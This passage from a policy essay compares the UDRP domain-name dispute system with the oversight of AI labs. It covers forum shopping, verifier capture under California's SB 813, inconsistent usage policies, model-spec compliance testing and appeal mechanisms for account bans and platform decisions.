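Among firms that switched once, 62 had lost their last case before leaving. Complainants lose only about 8 percent of cases, so we would expect about 18 if losing had nothing to do with leaving. These firms may have lost more often than average for other reasons, but the difference is large enough to suggest that some left because they lost. However, the 62 firms account for only 355 of the 26,977 cases.

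Almost all the rest come from firms that moved back and forth between providers. For each firm, the researchers built a statistical model to predict which provider it would choose. The model used the number of domain names in dispute, the parties' locations, the number of panelists the firm wanted, how quickly each provider had settled its earlier cases, and how often the firm had won with that provider in the past quarter. They then checked whether the predicted chance of choosing a provider rose with the firm's past win rate there. It did for 169 of the 291 firms, with an average correlation of 0.35 (1 would be a perfect match).

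This is a careful attempt to measure something that firms have no reason to admit, but it doesn't prove that a third of cases involved forum shopping. One problem is that the past win rate was an input to the model. A model can give some weight to an input by chance, and its predictions will then tend to follow that input. It would help to know how many firms chose providers with which they had done worse, but the study does not report that number.

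The headline figure also counts every case a flagged firm filed, including those it would have filed with the same provider anyway. A correlation of 0.35 means that past win rates account for only about an eighth of the variation in the predictions. A firm might also win more with a provider for the same reason it files there. For example, it might send its simplest cases to the provider with the simplest forms. Adjibi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for marketing, although WIPO and the Forum both send newsletters and some providers hold seminars for people likely to file.

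Even if all 26,977 cases involved forum shopping, that would be evidence only of what complainants' lawyers wanted, not of how panelists behaved. The study did not assess whether the decisions were right. Complainants' win rates also vary much less between providers than they did when eResolution was operating. Complainants win more than 70 percent of defended single-panelist cases at every provider except the small Canadian centre, where they win 63 percent. The rates may have converged because most complaints are strong, or because providers saw the one that was hardest on complainants go out of business.

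The researchers found much less evidence of personal conflicts of interest. Among the 20 busiest panelists at each provider, they identified 46 intellectual-property lawyers, 18 of whom belonged to firms that also represented complainants. They found only nine cases in which one of these panelists had ruled on a complaint from a company that the panelist's firm later represented. The firm's work for the company came an average of three years after the ruling, and never less than 384 days after it.

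That is reassuring about favours to particular clients, but less so about a lawyer whose firm earns its money from trademark owners in general and who therefore benefits from rules that suit them. Panels do sometimes rebuke the side that pays. They had found 596 times that a trademark owner brought a complaint in bad faith, but that is fewer than one in a hundred cases. Adjibi and colleagues note that panelists often avoid this finding because they have no guidelines for it.

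Together, the studies show that the UDRP gives providers a reason to favour complainants and that some complainants' lawyers respond to past results. The best evidence that a provider acted on that incentive is how the Forum assigned cases in its early years. Nobody has shown how many domain holders lost names they should have kept.

### Three ways to break the link

The simplest remedy is to assign cases to providers at random, so that no provider gains by pleasing complainants. Mueller objected that a slow or expensive provider would then get as much work as a good one. ICANN would have to police prices and quality, and the parties would probably pay for that. Adjibi and colleagues suggest a variation in which ICANN scores providers on published measures and assigns cases based on those scores.

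Mueller preferred to let registrars choose the provider. Registrars sell to both domain holders and trademark owners, so they have less reason to favour one side. A customer who disliked a registrar's choice could also move to another registrar. The arrangement would be awkward for the roughly 2 percent of complaints that cover names from several registrars.

Geist wanted three panelists in every defended case. The provider would lose most of its control over who decides, and panelists would have to justify their reasoning to one another. Complainants' lower win rate before three panelists is weak support for this, since those cases probably differ from single-panelist cases in other ways. The stronger argument is that each side helps choose the panel. Three-member panels would cost more but add little time. Adjibi and colleagues found that they took only about a week longer, and Kesan had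 earlier found them just as efficient as single panelists.

### When the judge is also the seller

An AI lab that writes and enforces its own usage policy earns money from the customers accused of breaking it. This gives the lab a reason to be too lenient, at least with customers it can't easily afford to lose. Under the UDRP, the accuser is the paying customer, so the fear is instead that panelists will be too hard on the accused.

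Suppose that a person with a $20 subscription and a company that spends millions of dollars a year both use a model in the same borderline way. The lab loses almost nothing by closing the subscriber's account, but closing the company's account would lose it millions in revenue, and the employees who decide know that this revenue helps fund their salaries. The lab might still act, because a scandal could cost more than the customer is worth. But that commercial incentive is least reliable when outsiders are unlikely to find out.

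The pressure is greater when a lab applies its safety framework to its own model. A UDRP provider that rules against a complainant risks losing one customer, while a lab that finds its newest model too dangerous to release may lose the income from its main product as competitors keep selling theirs.

Outsiders also have less chance of detecting bias. Nobody can repeat Geist's count for a lab, because labs don't publish a full list of the accounts they investigated, with the decision in each case and how much the customer was spending.

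Outside groups already review some of the labs' safety work, but they can also come to depend on the labs. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that OpenAI paid for the credits that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used in an inquiry into a hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The inquiry used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which labs charge for their models. An investigator that needs hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of a lab's services has a reason to stay on good terms with it, though this doesn't mean that METR went easy on OpenAI.

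### California's independent verifiers

In September 2026, California passed SB 813, a law to create a class of approved private verifiers. A verifier would assess the risks of an AI system and explain its methods. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for approval.

The law contains several protections against capture:

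- A developer may pay its verifier at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.
- A verifier must manage its conflicts of interest and stay free of the developer's control.
- The agency must have procedures for suspending or removing a verifier, including for conflicts of interest or misleading reports.
- Verifiers must report each year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding.

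The ban on payment by result would not have solved the UDRP's problem, because UDRP fees already do not depend on the result. The pressure comes from the hope of future business, since complainants choose the provider. SB 813 neither says who chooses the verifier nor assigns one at random, so a developer that wants an assessment can likewise approach the verifier it expects to be most lenient.

A verifier is in a weaker position than a UDRP provider in one respect. A trademark owner who dislikes every provider has to give up or go to court, which costs far more. A California Senate press release describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework, so a developer that dislikes every verifier can skip the assessment. A strict verifier therefore has to compete with that option as well as with lenient verifiers.

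Still, the final law offers less reward for a favourable assessment than earlier versions did. The bill originally gave a developer immunity from civil claims over harm caused by a model that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A softer version, in the drafting history at CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Either version would have made a lenient verifier very valuable to developers. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the outcome.

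Capture can also happen while a state is writing the rules. An amendment on 24 August 2026 removed a planned state commission on AI standards from a bill that the governor signed about two weeks later. In a letter to legislators, BSA, a software industry group, welcomed this change and the removal of provisions for minimum state standards, though it still thought the bill premature. The agency must now consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It needs the engineers' knowledge, but consulting them will give their employers a say in who is qualified to check those companies.

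Other laws go further. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Even when audits are compulsory, a developer can still look for a lenient auditor if it picks the auditor itself.

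A newer California proposal, the Assure Act, would put outside safety auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). These auditors could see much more than visitors do, but they would also work every day beside the people they were judging. That makes it more important that someone other than the company can appoint and remove them.

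### Competing private regulators

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more ambitious system called regulatory markets. A government would choose a result, for example that a model must not make it easier for a non-state group to develop a biological weapon than it would be without AI. It would then license several private regulators to work out the tests and precautions needed to achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its requirements.

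Hadfield wants developers to have a choice of regulators because testing AI is an unsolved technical problem. Regulators that compete for customers would have a reason to invest in better and cheaper testing methods, and could attract private money to do so. A government office with a fixed budget might not keep up.

Hadfield accepts that private regulators would also want to please developers, but thinks the licence limits this. A regulator that fails to deliver the government's chosen result could lose its licence and all its customers. The threat would be believable because other regulators could take over its work. Competitors would also have a reason to tell the government if a rival was hiding risks. Hadfield argues that capture would probably be no more likely with private regulators than with public ones, who depend on politicians for their budgets and often hope to work in the industry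 later.

These protections are stronger than those in SB 813, but they depend on the government being able to tell when a private regulator has failed. That is feasible for self-driving cars, because accidents are frequent enough to count. It is much harder for biological weapons, because a lenient regulator and a strict one could both go years without an attack, and the government might learn which was which only after a catastrophe.

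Credit-rating agencies illustrate the risk of capture, since the firms selling investments generally chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, points out in The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that the agencies gave good ratings to very risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis and faced serious scrutiny only afterwards. Leicht does not reject private regulators altogether, but thinks governments must build up their own expertise at the same time. Hadfield's proposal also requires that expertise, since it works only if the government can oversee the regulators.

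### Would the UDRP remedies work for AI?

Random assignment would remove the developer's choice. A state could keep a list of approved verifiers for each kind of risk and draw one at random whenever a developer needed an assessment, with the developer still paying. This would weaken the incentive that Hadfield wants to create, because a company that invented a better test would get no more work than one that hadn't. Very few groups may be able to assess the most advanced models, in which case random assignment would achieve little.

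As a compromise, the developer could choose its regular verifier, and the state could draw a second one to repeat a sample of the assessments. The regular verifier would not know in advance which assessments would be repeated. If it kept missing problems that others found, the state would have grounds to remove it before anyone got hurt. The state could also adopt Adjibi and colleagues' idea of scoring verifiers, for instance by testing them on models with known faults and giving more work to those that find the faults.

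Three-member panels are harder to copy. They make the UDRP fairer because the respondent, who wants the opposite result from the complainant, helps choose the panel. A lab that asks for a safety assessment has no opposing party. If it chose all three verifiers, it would be paying for three friendly opinions. The state would have to take the opponent's role, so that the lab chooses one verifier, the state chooses another, and the third is drawn at random from the approved list.

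Three verifiers would cost more and would give more people access to a lab's secrets. A company that can afford to train a frontier model should be able to afford them without serious difficulty. Secrecy is a better reason for caution, especially if the work involves dangerous biological information or access to the model's weights. States could reserve full panels for decisions such as whether a lab may release a model that has crossed one of its own danger thresholds.

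Whichever method a state chooses, it should publish enough for someone to repeat Geist's count. For each assessment, it should list the verifier, who chose the verifier and whether the verifier found the precautions adequate, while keeping dangerous details secret. A high pass rate would not prove capture, any more than a high win rate does, but outsiders could see if developers kept leaving strict verifiers for lenient ones. The annual reports that SB 813 requires cover methods and funding, but a verifier could complete one without disclosing whether it had ever found a model unsafe.

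## Consistency: whether like cases are decided alike

Consistency means that like cases get like results. Even an independent panelist can treat a domain holder unfairly if another panelist would have ruled the other way on the same facts. Consistency can fail because two panelists disagree around the same time, or because panelists as a group change their minds over the years. Panelists may also agree with one another while departing from the written rule.

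In *The Best Laid Plans*, Stewart (2001) accused the first panelists of departing from the rule. WIPO had left personal and geographical names out of the procedure, but within months panelists were ruling on both. Later panels kept transferring the names of famous people, so they departed from the rule fairly consistently.

### Case law without binding precedent

The UDRP has no appeal, and no panel has to follow another panel's decision. The first panelists also had almost no law to work with. Levine, in *How Did a UDRP Jurisprudence Come to be Built*, counts a few American court cases and one British case.

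Publishing decisions made up for much of this. ICANN requires providers to publish them, so lawyers could cite earlier decisions and panelists could see how their colleagues had ruled. In February 2001, a panel deciding who should have lifemagazine.com wrote that the result should depend on more than "what panelist you draw", as CircleID's *The Emergence of Consensus in the UDRP* (2017) recounts. The panelist David Bernstein went further and argued that panels had a duty to follow a consensus once it had formed.

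WIPO began summarising that consensus in 2005, in a guide called the Overview. Each entry has a question, such as whether a criticism site can be legitimate, and the answer most panels have reached, with citations. Early editions gave both views where panels disagreed. The work is slow; the second edition took a year and a half, according to O'Raghallaigh's *The domain-dispute bible updated*.

The current edition, version 3.1, came out on 17 February 2026. It draws on more than 1,400 decisions by nearly 300 panelists, up from 380 decisions for the 2011 edition. The Overview is not binding, but in announcing the new edition WIPO (2026) described it as "cited in nearly every UDRP pleading and decision". WIPO has an interest in promoting its own guide, but critics confirm its influence. Levine reports complaints that panels cite it as if it were the law.

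A trademark owner who unreasonably ignores settled case law risks a finding that the complaint was abusive, while a panelist who ignores it faces no formal penalty. But the provider need not appoint that panelist again, so panelists' dependence on providers, which makes people worry about capture, may also make their decisions more consistent.

Panel decisions have also changed how the UDRP is applied without any amendment to its text. In 2000 a panel transferred crew.com to the clothing company J. Crew, partly because the holder was a speculator who registered names to resell them. One panelist dissented, arguing that investing in domain names was a legitimate business. Later panels gradually adopted the dissenter's view, and WIPO's current guidance is that buying a name to resell it can be acceptable if the holder does not exploit someone else's trademark. A holder in the same position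 might well keep the name today.

It is hard to measure how consistent panelists now are. Levine reports that Bernstein dismissed 45 percent of complaints, while another panelist, D. Osborne, transferred 97 percent of the disputed names. But providers generally send the clearest cases to panelists other than Bernstein, so the two may have judged very different complaints. A fair test would give the same case file to many panelists.

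### Sites that criticise a brand under its own name

Suppose an unhappy customer registers a company's name as a domain and publishes complaints there, without selling anything. The policy protects fair and non-commercial use, but it leaves open whether this protection covers a domain name that looks like the company's own.

By 2005 panels had split over criticism sites. Some thought that a right to criticise did not include a right to use the trademark as the site's address. Others looked at the site's content and let the domain holder keep the name if the criticism was fair and non-commercial.

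One panelist tried to end the split by applying national law. CircleID's *Dead Ends* (2019) traces the idea to a 2007 dissent over ringostarr.mobi. Both parties were based in Britain, but any later lawsuit would have gone to an American court, so the dissenter wanted the panel to decide as that court probably would. The panelist developed the idea in *Sermo* (2008). Under this approach, parties would know in advance which of the two views applied to them, and courts would have less reason to disregard the result.

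Other panelists objected that this would break the UDRP into different systems for different countries. The 2017 Overview adopted a compromise based mainly on the domain name. If the domain name is identical to the trademark, panels usually treat it as impersonation, even when the criticism is genuine. If it adds a hostile word, as in trademarksucks.com, the domain name's holder usually has a legitimate interest if the criticism is genuine and non-commercial.

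The panelist who devised the national-law approach gave it up in 2019 in *Dover Downs*, a case about doverdownsnews.com. The panelist still defended the approach's benefits, but thought it equally important for the UDRP to take one consistent view, so that results would "not depend on the panel assigned". Because nobody could have compelled the change, it is a strong sign of how much panelists value consistency.

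The compromise has mostly settled how panels treat domain names identical to a trademark. The Internet Commerce Association's *“Free Speech” Under the UDRP* reports that a panel applied the impersonation test to lumsa.university even though it accepted that the site was critical and non-commercial. Some panels have given American parties the benefit of American free-speech law, but WIPO now says that panels are generally moving away from this.

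Panels still disagree about whether criticism is genuine. Domain Incite reports that one company owned both miraplex.sucks and bioderma.sucks, which led to the same kind of page, filled with material copied from other sites. The company made the same free-speech defence in both cases, but won the first and lost the second. A commentator for CircleID (2022) argued that the panel in the StopSpectrum.com case had mistaken genuine criticism for abuse, even by the panel's own definition.

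Consistency also put critics at a disadvantage. According to CircleID, panels may now count doubts about a site in the trademark owner's favour, especially if the domain holder does not respond. An American who criticises a company at a domain that exactly matches its name may also lose before a panel, even with a defence that an American court would accept.

### Names registered before the trademark existed

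A holder who registered a domain name in 2004 cannot have been targeting a trademark that a company first used in 2008. For almost ten years, panels dismissed complaints against such holders because the complainant could not prove bad-faith registration.

M. Scott Donahey, who had decided the first UDRP case, challenged this in July 2009 in a case over mummygold.com. Donahey pointed to another part of the policy, in which every holder promises not to knowingly use the name illegally, and reasoned that breaking that promise later could retroactively put the registration itself in bad faith. The facts did not justify a transfer there, but the next month, in the Octogen case mentioned earlier, Donahey used the theory to transfer a name that the holder had registered two years before the trademark existed.

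Another panelist, Richard Lyon, rejected this reasoning in a March 2010 case over sporto.com but reached a similar conclusion. He decided that renewing a name could count as registering it again, so a holder who began to abuse the name after first registering it could lose it.

Most panelists rejected both theories. The fullest history is the Internet Commerce Association's *The Rise and Fall of the UDRP Theory of ‘Retroactive Bad Faith’*. In 2012 a unanimous three-member panel declined to follow Donahey, noting that several others had considered and rejected the argument. Lyon sat on a panel that rejected retroactive bad faith in 2016, and Donahey sat on one in March 2017. Both panels also found that the complainant had abused the procedure.

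The association's members gained from this outcome, but WIPO agrees that later panels did not follow the theory. Panels make an exception for people who register a name to exploit a trademark they know is coming, for example after hearing news of a merger or learning of a product at work. Otherwise, the question is about as settled as it can be without an amendment.

WIPO may have prolonged the dispute by describing the theory as a developing area in its 2011 Overview, although only a handful of panelists had adopted it. The association argues that this encouraged trademark owners to file hopeless complaints. That is plausible, but panels were also becoming clearer about when they could call a complaint abusive, so a rise in such findings may overstate the rise in abuse. WIPO dropped the guidance from its 2017 edition (CircleID, *ICA Applauds WIPO for Removing Misguided Retroactive Bad Faith*,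 2017).

Panelists took about eight years to reject a theory that had few supporters and conflicted with the word "and" in the policy. Disagreement over criticism sites was harder to resolve because the policy's text did not settle the matter and national traditions of free speech differ.

### When a complaint is abusive

Panels have done less to agree on when a trademark owner has misused the UDRP. ICANN's rules require a panel to declare a complaint abusive if the owner brought it in bad faith, but leave panelists to decide what counts as bad faith.

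Adjibi and colleagues counted the reasons that panels gave in the 596 decisions mentioned earlier. Panels could give more than one.

| Reason for finding the complaint abusive | Decisions |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the holder registered the name in bad faith | 351 |
| Complainant acquired the trademark long after the holder registered the name | 290 |
| Misleading or incomplete claims | 210 |
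| Complainant knew that the holder had legitimate rights | 204 |
| Complainant filed after failing to buy the name | 169 |

The Overview lists eight kinds of reason for these findings, including false evidence and a case that the complainant should have known would fail, so the claim that panelists have no guidelines is slightly too strong. But the list only records reasons panels have given and doesn't set a standard for when to make the finding. Panels agree that losing the case is not enough to justify it, yet the most common reason is that the complainant had no evidence on a point it needed to prove. Each panelist has to decide how weak a complaint must be. Some panels also expect more of complainants who have lawyers.

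Assuming complainants lose about 8 percent of cases, panels found roughly one in twelve of the failed complaints abusive. This rate is a poor measure of actual abuse because a finding of abuse carries no fine, so respondents have little reason to spend money arguing for one.

### One campaign leaflet under three usage policies

UDRP panelists all interpret the same policy, but each AI lab writes its own. In Klyman's 2024 survey of 30 developers, nine policies restricted political content, eight restricted medical advice and seven restricted surveillance. A request on any of these subjects could therefore violate one company's policy and be allowed under another's.

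Suppose a candidate for a town council asks a chatbot to write an honest campaign leaflet. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibited political campaigning. Anthropic had also broadly banned campaign material, but in September 2025 it narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target particular voters, so the leaflet was acceptable under the new policy. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibited misleading claims about democratic processes, but not campaigning itself.

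These differences are not necessarily unfair, since the candidate can choose another lab and people reasonably disagree about AI in politics. Conflicts within one lab's own rules are a bigger problem. The February 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, allowed persuasive political writing for a broad audience. A model could therefore follow the Model Spec by writing the leaflet, even though the candidate broke OpenAI's usage policy by asking for it.

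Klyman explains that such gaps can arise because a usage policy governs the customer and a behaviour policy governs the model, and the two may not cover the same things. A lab may also want its contract to prohibit more than its model refuses, so that it keeps the right to act against a customer whose purpose the model couldn't detect. But the candidate can't tell from the model's help whether the leaflet is allowed.

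### The model makes the first ruling

Many requests never reach an employee who could apply the usage policy, because labs train their models to refuse requests that would break it. A refusal is therefore often the first ruling on a request and probably, in most cases, the last. Klyman notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse requests for illicit advice, and that Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 wrongly treated harmless requests as violations.

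Consistency is harder to check in a model's refusals than in a panel's decisions. A refusal may come with a one-line explanation or none, and the explanation may not match what caused the refusal. The next user cannot see or cite the refusal. Models' answers also usually involve some randomness, so the same person may get help by asking again.

A lab can change its rulings much faster than UDRP panelists can. Panels took years to accept domain investment, and anyone could follow the argument in their decisions. A lab that replaces its model may change the outcome of millions of requests overnight, and users might notice only that a request that worked last week no longer does.

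But a model is far easier to test than a panelist, because researchers can give it the same request a thousand times. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 of the developers' statements about how their models should behave. They generated requests aimed at each statement, had the developers' own models judge whether the answers complied, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent.

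Using a developer's own model as the judge makes the test easier to pass, because the judge may share the tested model's blind spots. A model that fails this test violates its developer's rules even when the developer's own model applies them. But the requests were artificial, so the results cannot show how often ordinary users encounter such violations.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for places where the rules are unclear. They wrote scenarios that forced a choice between two legitimate values, such as being helpful to a business and being fair to its customers, and gave them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios.

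The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. In scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, frequent violations of the spec were 5 to 13 times as common. The models that judged compliance also often disagreed with one another, which suggests that some of the spec's text supports more than one reading. Disagreement between UDRP panelists about criticism sites exposed the same kind of ambiguity, but only after years of real disputes.

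### Why labs have no case law

Labs can find unclear rules quickly, but they publish very little about how they resolve the ambiguities in actual cases, so users cannot cite an earlier decision to ask for the same treatment.

Privacy is one good reason for this. A domain name is public before anyone complains about it, whereas a conversation with a chatbot may reveal someone's illness, legal troubles or employer's secrets. Removing the person's name may not be enough if other details identify them. Security is another reason, since explaining why a filter blocked one question about a virus could help an attacker word the next one.

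Neither reason justifies silence about everything. Explaining why a town council candidate can or can't have a leaflet written would not help an attacker. A lab could change the facts of real cases to protect the people involved, then publish the ruling and the reasons. It could start with subjects where users often disagree with it, such as political writing, medical advice and legitimate security research. Klyman warns that strict enforcement can hinder researchers, who would benefit from knowing in advance what is allowed.

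OpenAI's Model Spec already includes useful worked examples, but OpenAI chooses them and knows which answer it wants. The UDRP's hard questions came from parties with opposing interests, and a panelist had to explain the answer to the losing party.

A lab could also compile its own Overview, perhaps with other labs to see where their rulings differ. It would need to publish enough of the underlying cases for outsiders to check the summary. When WIPO's 2011 Overview gave too much weight to retroactive bad faith, panelists and domain investors could show the error because they had read the decisions.

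## Appeal and outside review

A company can offer good appeals and still escape review of its own conduct. An appeal helps a user whose account a lab has closed and who wants that decision reconsidered, but not someone who suspects the lab has ignored its own safety framework and wants an outsider to examine it.

The UDRP has no internal appeal, though the loser can sue. Online platforms provide better evidence on appeals because they handle far more of them. UDRP panels also cannot judge ICANN, which makes the rules, but applicants for new domain endings have used a separate ICANN review procedure to challenge it for almost two decades.

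### Content ID disputes

YouTube's Content ID system compares uploaded videos with recordings and films that rights holders have supplied. When it finds a match, the rights holder can block the video or take a share of its advertising money. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that rights holders chose the advertising money in more than 90 percent of that year's claims.

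An uploader can dispute a claim for free, but the dispute goes to the company that made the claim. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the claim expires if that company does not respond within 30 days. If the company upholds its claim, the uploader can appeal, and the company must then drop the claim or file a formal legal request to remove the video. An uploader who also contests the removal gets the video back unless the company sues. In 2025, only 10,698 claims reached that stage, and fewer than 1 percent led to a lawsuit.

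The claimant therefore decides the first dispute, yet more than 65 percent of disputes in 2024 ended in the uploader's favour. YouTube counts an expired claim as a win for the uploader. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube's Copyright Transparency Report*, discussing figures from 2021, called that dubious when the uploader has had to wait a month, but accepted that claimants were not rejecting every dispute. The high rate doesn't show that claimants are fair judges, because a company with millions of claims may let one lapse when the video earns almost nothing.

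The deadline still helps uploaders a lot, because a claimant who ignores a dispute loses the claim. By contrast, a lab that ignores a banned user's appeal leaves the ban in place.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts, began hearing appeals about Facebook and Instagram posts in 2020. It now also covers Threads, and in January 2026 it took its first case about a permanent account ban. Users pay nothing to appeal. Meta funds the board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take back money it has given the trust, but the board will eventually need more.

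The board picks its own cases and takes very few. In 2023 it received nearly 400,000 appeals and issued 53 decisions, about 90 percent of which overturned Meta's original decision. In many of those cases, Meta had admitted its mistake before the board ruled, when the board asked about the post.

Meta must obey the Oversight Board's ruling on whether a post stays up, unless doing so would break the law. It can reject the board's advice about its policies, but has to reply publicly within 60 days. In 2023, the board ordered Meta to remove a Facebook video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened political opponents with violence. It also advised Meta to suspend his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

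Meta takes much of the board's advice. In 2022 the board made 32 recommendations about a programme that gave celebrities and politicians gentler moderation, and Meta agreed to adopt 26 at least in part. But the board has no say over when Meta changes its rules. In January 2025 Meta loosened its hate-speech policy and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme, and the board could only criticise the changes afterwards.

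### Dispute bodies under European law

Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, lets users take a dispute with a platform to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. The user chooses the body and pays little or nothing, while the platform normally pays a fee whether it wins or loses. Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust, initially charged the platform €95 and the user €5, and refunded the user's fee if the user won.

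Platforms have to engage with these bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions. By the European Commission's count, the bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed. Appeals Centre Europe reported a higher rate of about three quarters in its first transparency report that September. Its figure includes default decisions, which it made in the user's favor because the platform had not supplied the disputed content.

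The law forbids tying decision-makers' pay to the outcome of a case. But like a UDRP provider, a dispute body that wants more cases has a reason to please the side that chooses it, which here is the user. Platforms can protect themselves by ignoring decisions they think are wrong, but when they do, a user who won fairly gets nothing.

### Appealing a ban from an AI lab

Anthropic reported that it banned about 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. It received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, or 3 percent of those appealed. Anthropic's own staff decide these appeals. OpenAI also lets banned users appeal to the company, but its reports on malicious use include no comparable totals.

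A banned user might still have a legal claim. OpenAI's terms send most claims by American users to private arbitration. The arbitrator is an outsider, but decides only whether the company broke the law or its contract. If the contract lets the company close accounts at its discretion, the user has little basis for claiming a breach. Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act is also unlikely to help, because it covers platforms that spread users' content to the public, and most chatbot conversations are private.

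| System | Who pays | Who decides | What binds the company | Share of appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content ID, first dispute | YouTube | The company that made the claim | An expired or released claim ends | Over 65% (2024) |
| Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | Outside experts | The ruling on the post or account | About 90% of decided cases (2023) |
| EU dispute bodies | Mostly the platform | A certified outside body | Nothing | 52% of closed cases (first half of 2025) |
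| Anthropic account bans | Anthropic | Anthropic | Nothing beyond its own decision | About 3% (second half of 2025) |

Cost is a weak reason to exclude outside reviewers. At the Dublin centre's combined charge of €100 a case, outside decisions on all 52,000 appeals would have cost Anthropic about €5 million for the half-year. Privacy is a better reason, because a reviewer would have to read the user's conversations, but the user could consent to that when filing. If appeals were free, a fraudster with a thousand banned accounts could file a thousand of them. A small deposit, refunded to users who win, would discourage this without deterring many honest users.

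### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

A reversal rate covers only the decisions that someone appealed, and people who appeal are not a random sample. These figures therefore do not show that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes than YouTube's claimants.

Content ID shows how little a reversal rate can reveal about the overall error rate. TorrentFreak reports that uploaders disputed 0.54 percent of automated claims in 2024. Out of 10,000 such claims, uploaders would dispute 54 and win about 35, a reversal rate of 65 percent. Nobody tested the other 9,946. If they were all correct, and every reversed claim was wrong, the overall error rate would be about a third of one percent. If one in ten of them was wrong, it would be about 10 percent, with the same reversal rate.

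Uploaders may leave a wrong claim undisputed because the video earns little or because they fear a copyright penalty if the dispute escalates. They disputed 1.13 percent of manual claims, about twice the rate for automated claims. People may make more mistakes than the software, or they may handle the less obvious matches, which are more open to dispute.

The Oversight Board's 90 percent is even less informative about Meta's ordinary decisions, since the board looks for difficult or important cases and for clear mistakes. Anthropic's 3 percent may instead be low because many of the banned accounts belong to spammers, who create them in bulk and lose nothing by appealing. If 1 percent of the bans that nobody appealed were mistakes, there would be about 14,000 such mistakes, eight times as many bans as Anthropic reversed.

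To estimate its error rate, a lab would have to take a random sample of its bans, including those nobody appealed, and have someone decide each case again without knowing the original result. It should also sample accounts that it investigated and left open, because appeals come only from people it punished. A few thousand cases would give a useful estimate, and an outside reviewer could publish the totals without revealing anyone's conversations.

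### The .xxx case against ICANN

Unlike these appeals, ICANN's Independent Review Process tests whether an organisation has kept its promises about its own conduct. Someone harmed by an ICANN decision can ask a panel of outside arbitrators whether the decision violated ICANN's bylaws, which bind the organisation itself.

The first case to reach a decision concerned .xxx, a proposed domain ending for pornography. In 2004, a company called ICM Registry applied to run it, and in June 2005 ICANN's board voted to start negotiating a contract. Several governments then objected, including the United States, which still supervised ICANN. The board rejected the application in March 2007, and ICM filed for review the next year.

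ICANN argued that the panel should defer to the board's judgment, but the panel examined the facts for itself. In February 2010 it found, by two votes to one, that the board had accepted in 2005 that ICM met the criteria, and that reopening the question broke ICANN's promise to apply its documented policies neutrally and fairly. ICANN had to pay the panel's costs of about $474,000.

The panel also held that its findings were only advisory. ICANN could have ignored them, but its board approved .xxx in March 2011 despite continuing opposition from governments. ICANN was trying to persuade the world that it could govern itself without American supervision, and defying its own review panel would have weakened its case.

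In 2013 ICANN tried to make the next case easier to defend by amending its bylaws to narrow the test it had failed. Panels would now concentrate on whether the board had avoided conflicts of interest, gathered enough facts and used independent judgment.

The larger change came in October 2016, when the US government gave up its remaining role. People who feared an unsupervised ICANN had demanded stronger review in exchange. Under the new bylaws, panels decide for themselves whether ICANN broke its rules, and courts can enforce their decisions. ICANN pays the panel's fees, and a panel can recommend that ICANN delay a disputed action until the case ends. The bylaws also call for a standing group of trained panelists, but ICANN was still working out how to choose them more than five years later.

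### What winning was worth

Sophia Bekele, whose company applied for the .africa domain, argues that these improvements missed the main problem. Her CircleID article, *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, describes claimants who spent heavily and won but got very little. It puts the legal fees for one case in the millions of dollars.

Bekele's company won in 2015. The panel found that ICANN had violated its bylaws when it stopped the application after governments objected. ICANN then resumed its evaluation, decided the company lacked enough support from African governments, and gave .africa to a rival. Bekele says the case also uncovered misconduct by ICANN staff, but that a procedural rule kept a court from hearing this evidence.

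Dot Registry, which wanted to run the domain endings .inc, .llc and .llp, won its case against ICANN in 2016. ICANN had to pay it $235,000 in fees but still did not give it the endings. The registrar Namecheap brought a case after ICANN removed price caps from its contracts for .org and .info. Namecheap won on transparency, but the contracts did not change. Its case was heard under the strengthened rules, which made decisions binding, so that reform had not ensured that winning a case would change the outcome.

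Bekele is a disappointed claimant and chose the examples. Other applicants did succeed. ICM got .xxx, and Amazon got .amazon after winning a review in 2017, though Bekele attributes that result to political intervention. If ICANN breaks its rules while rejecting a weak application, the applicant deserves a new decision that follows the rules, but ICANN may fairly reject the application again.

A panel can declare that ICANN broke its bylaws, but it generally cannot make the decision that ICANN should have made. The ruling binds ICANN to reconsider, but ICANN may want the same result as before, so the party that won may gain little.

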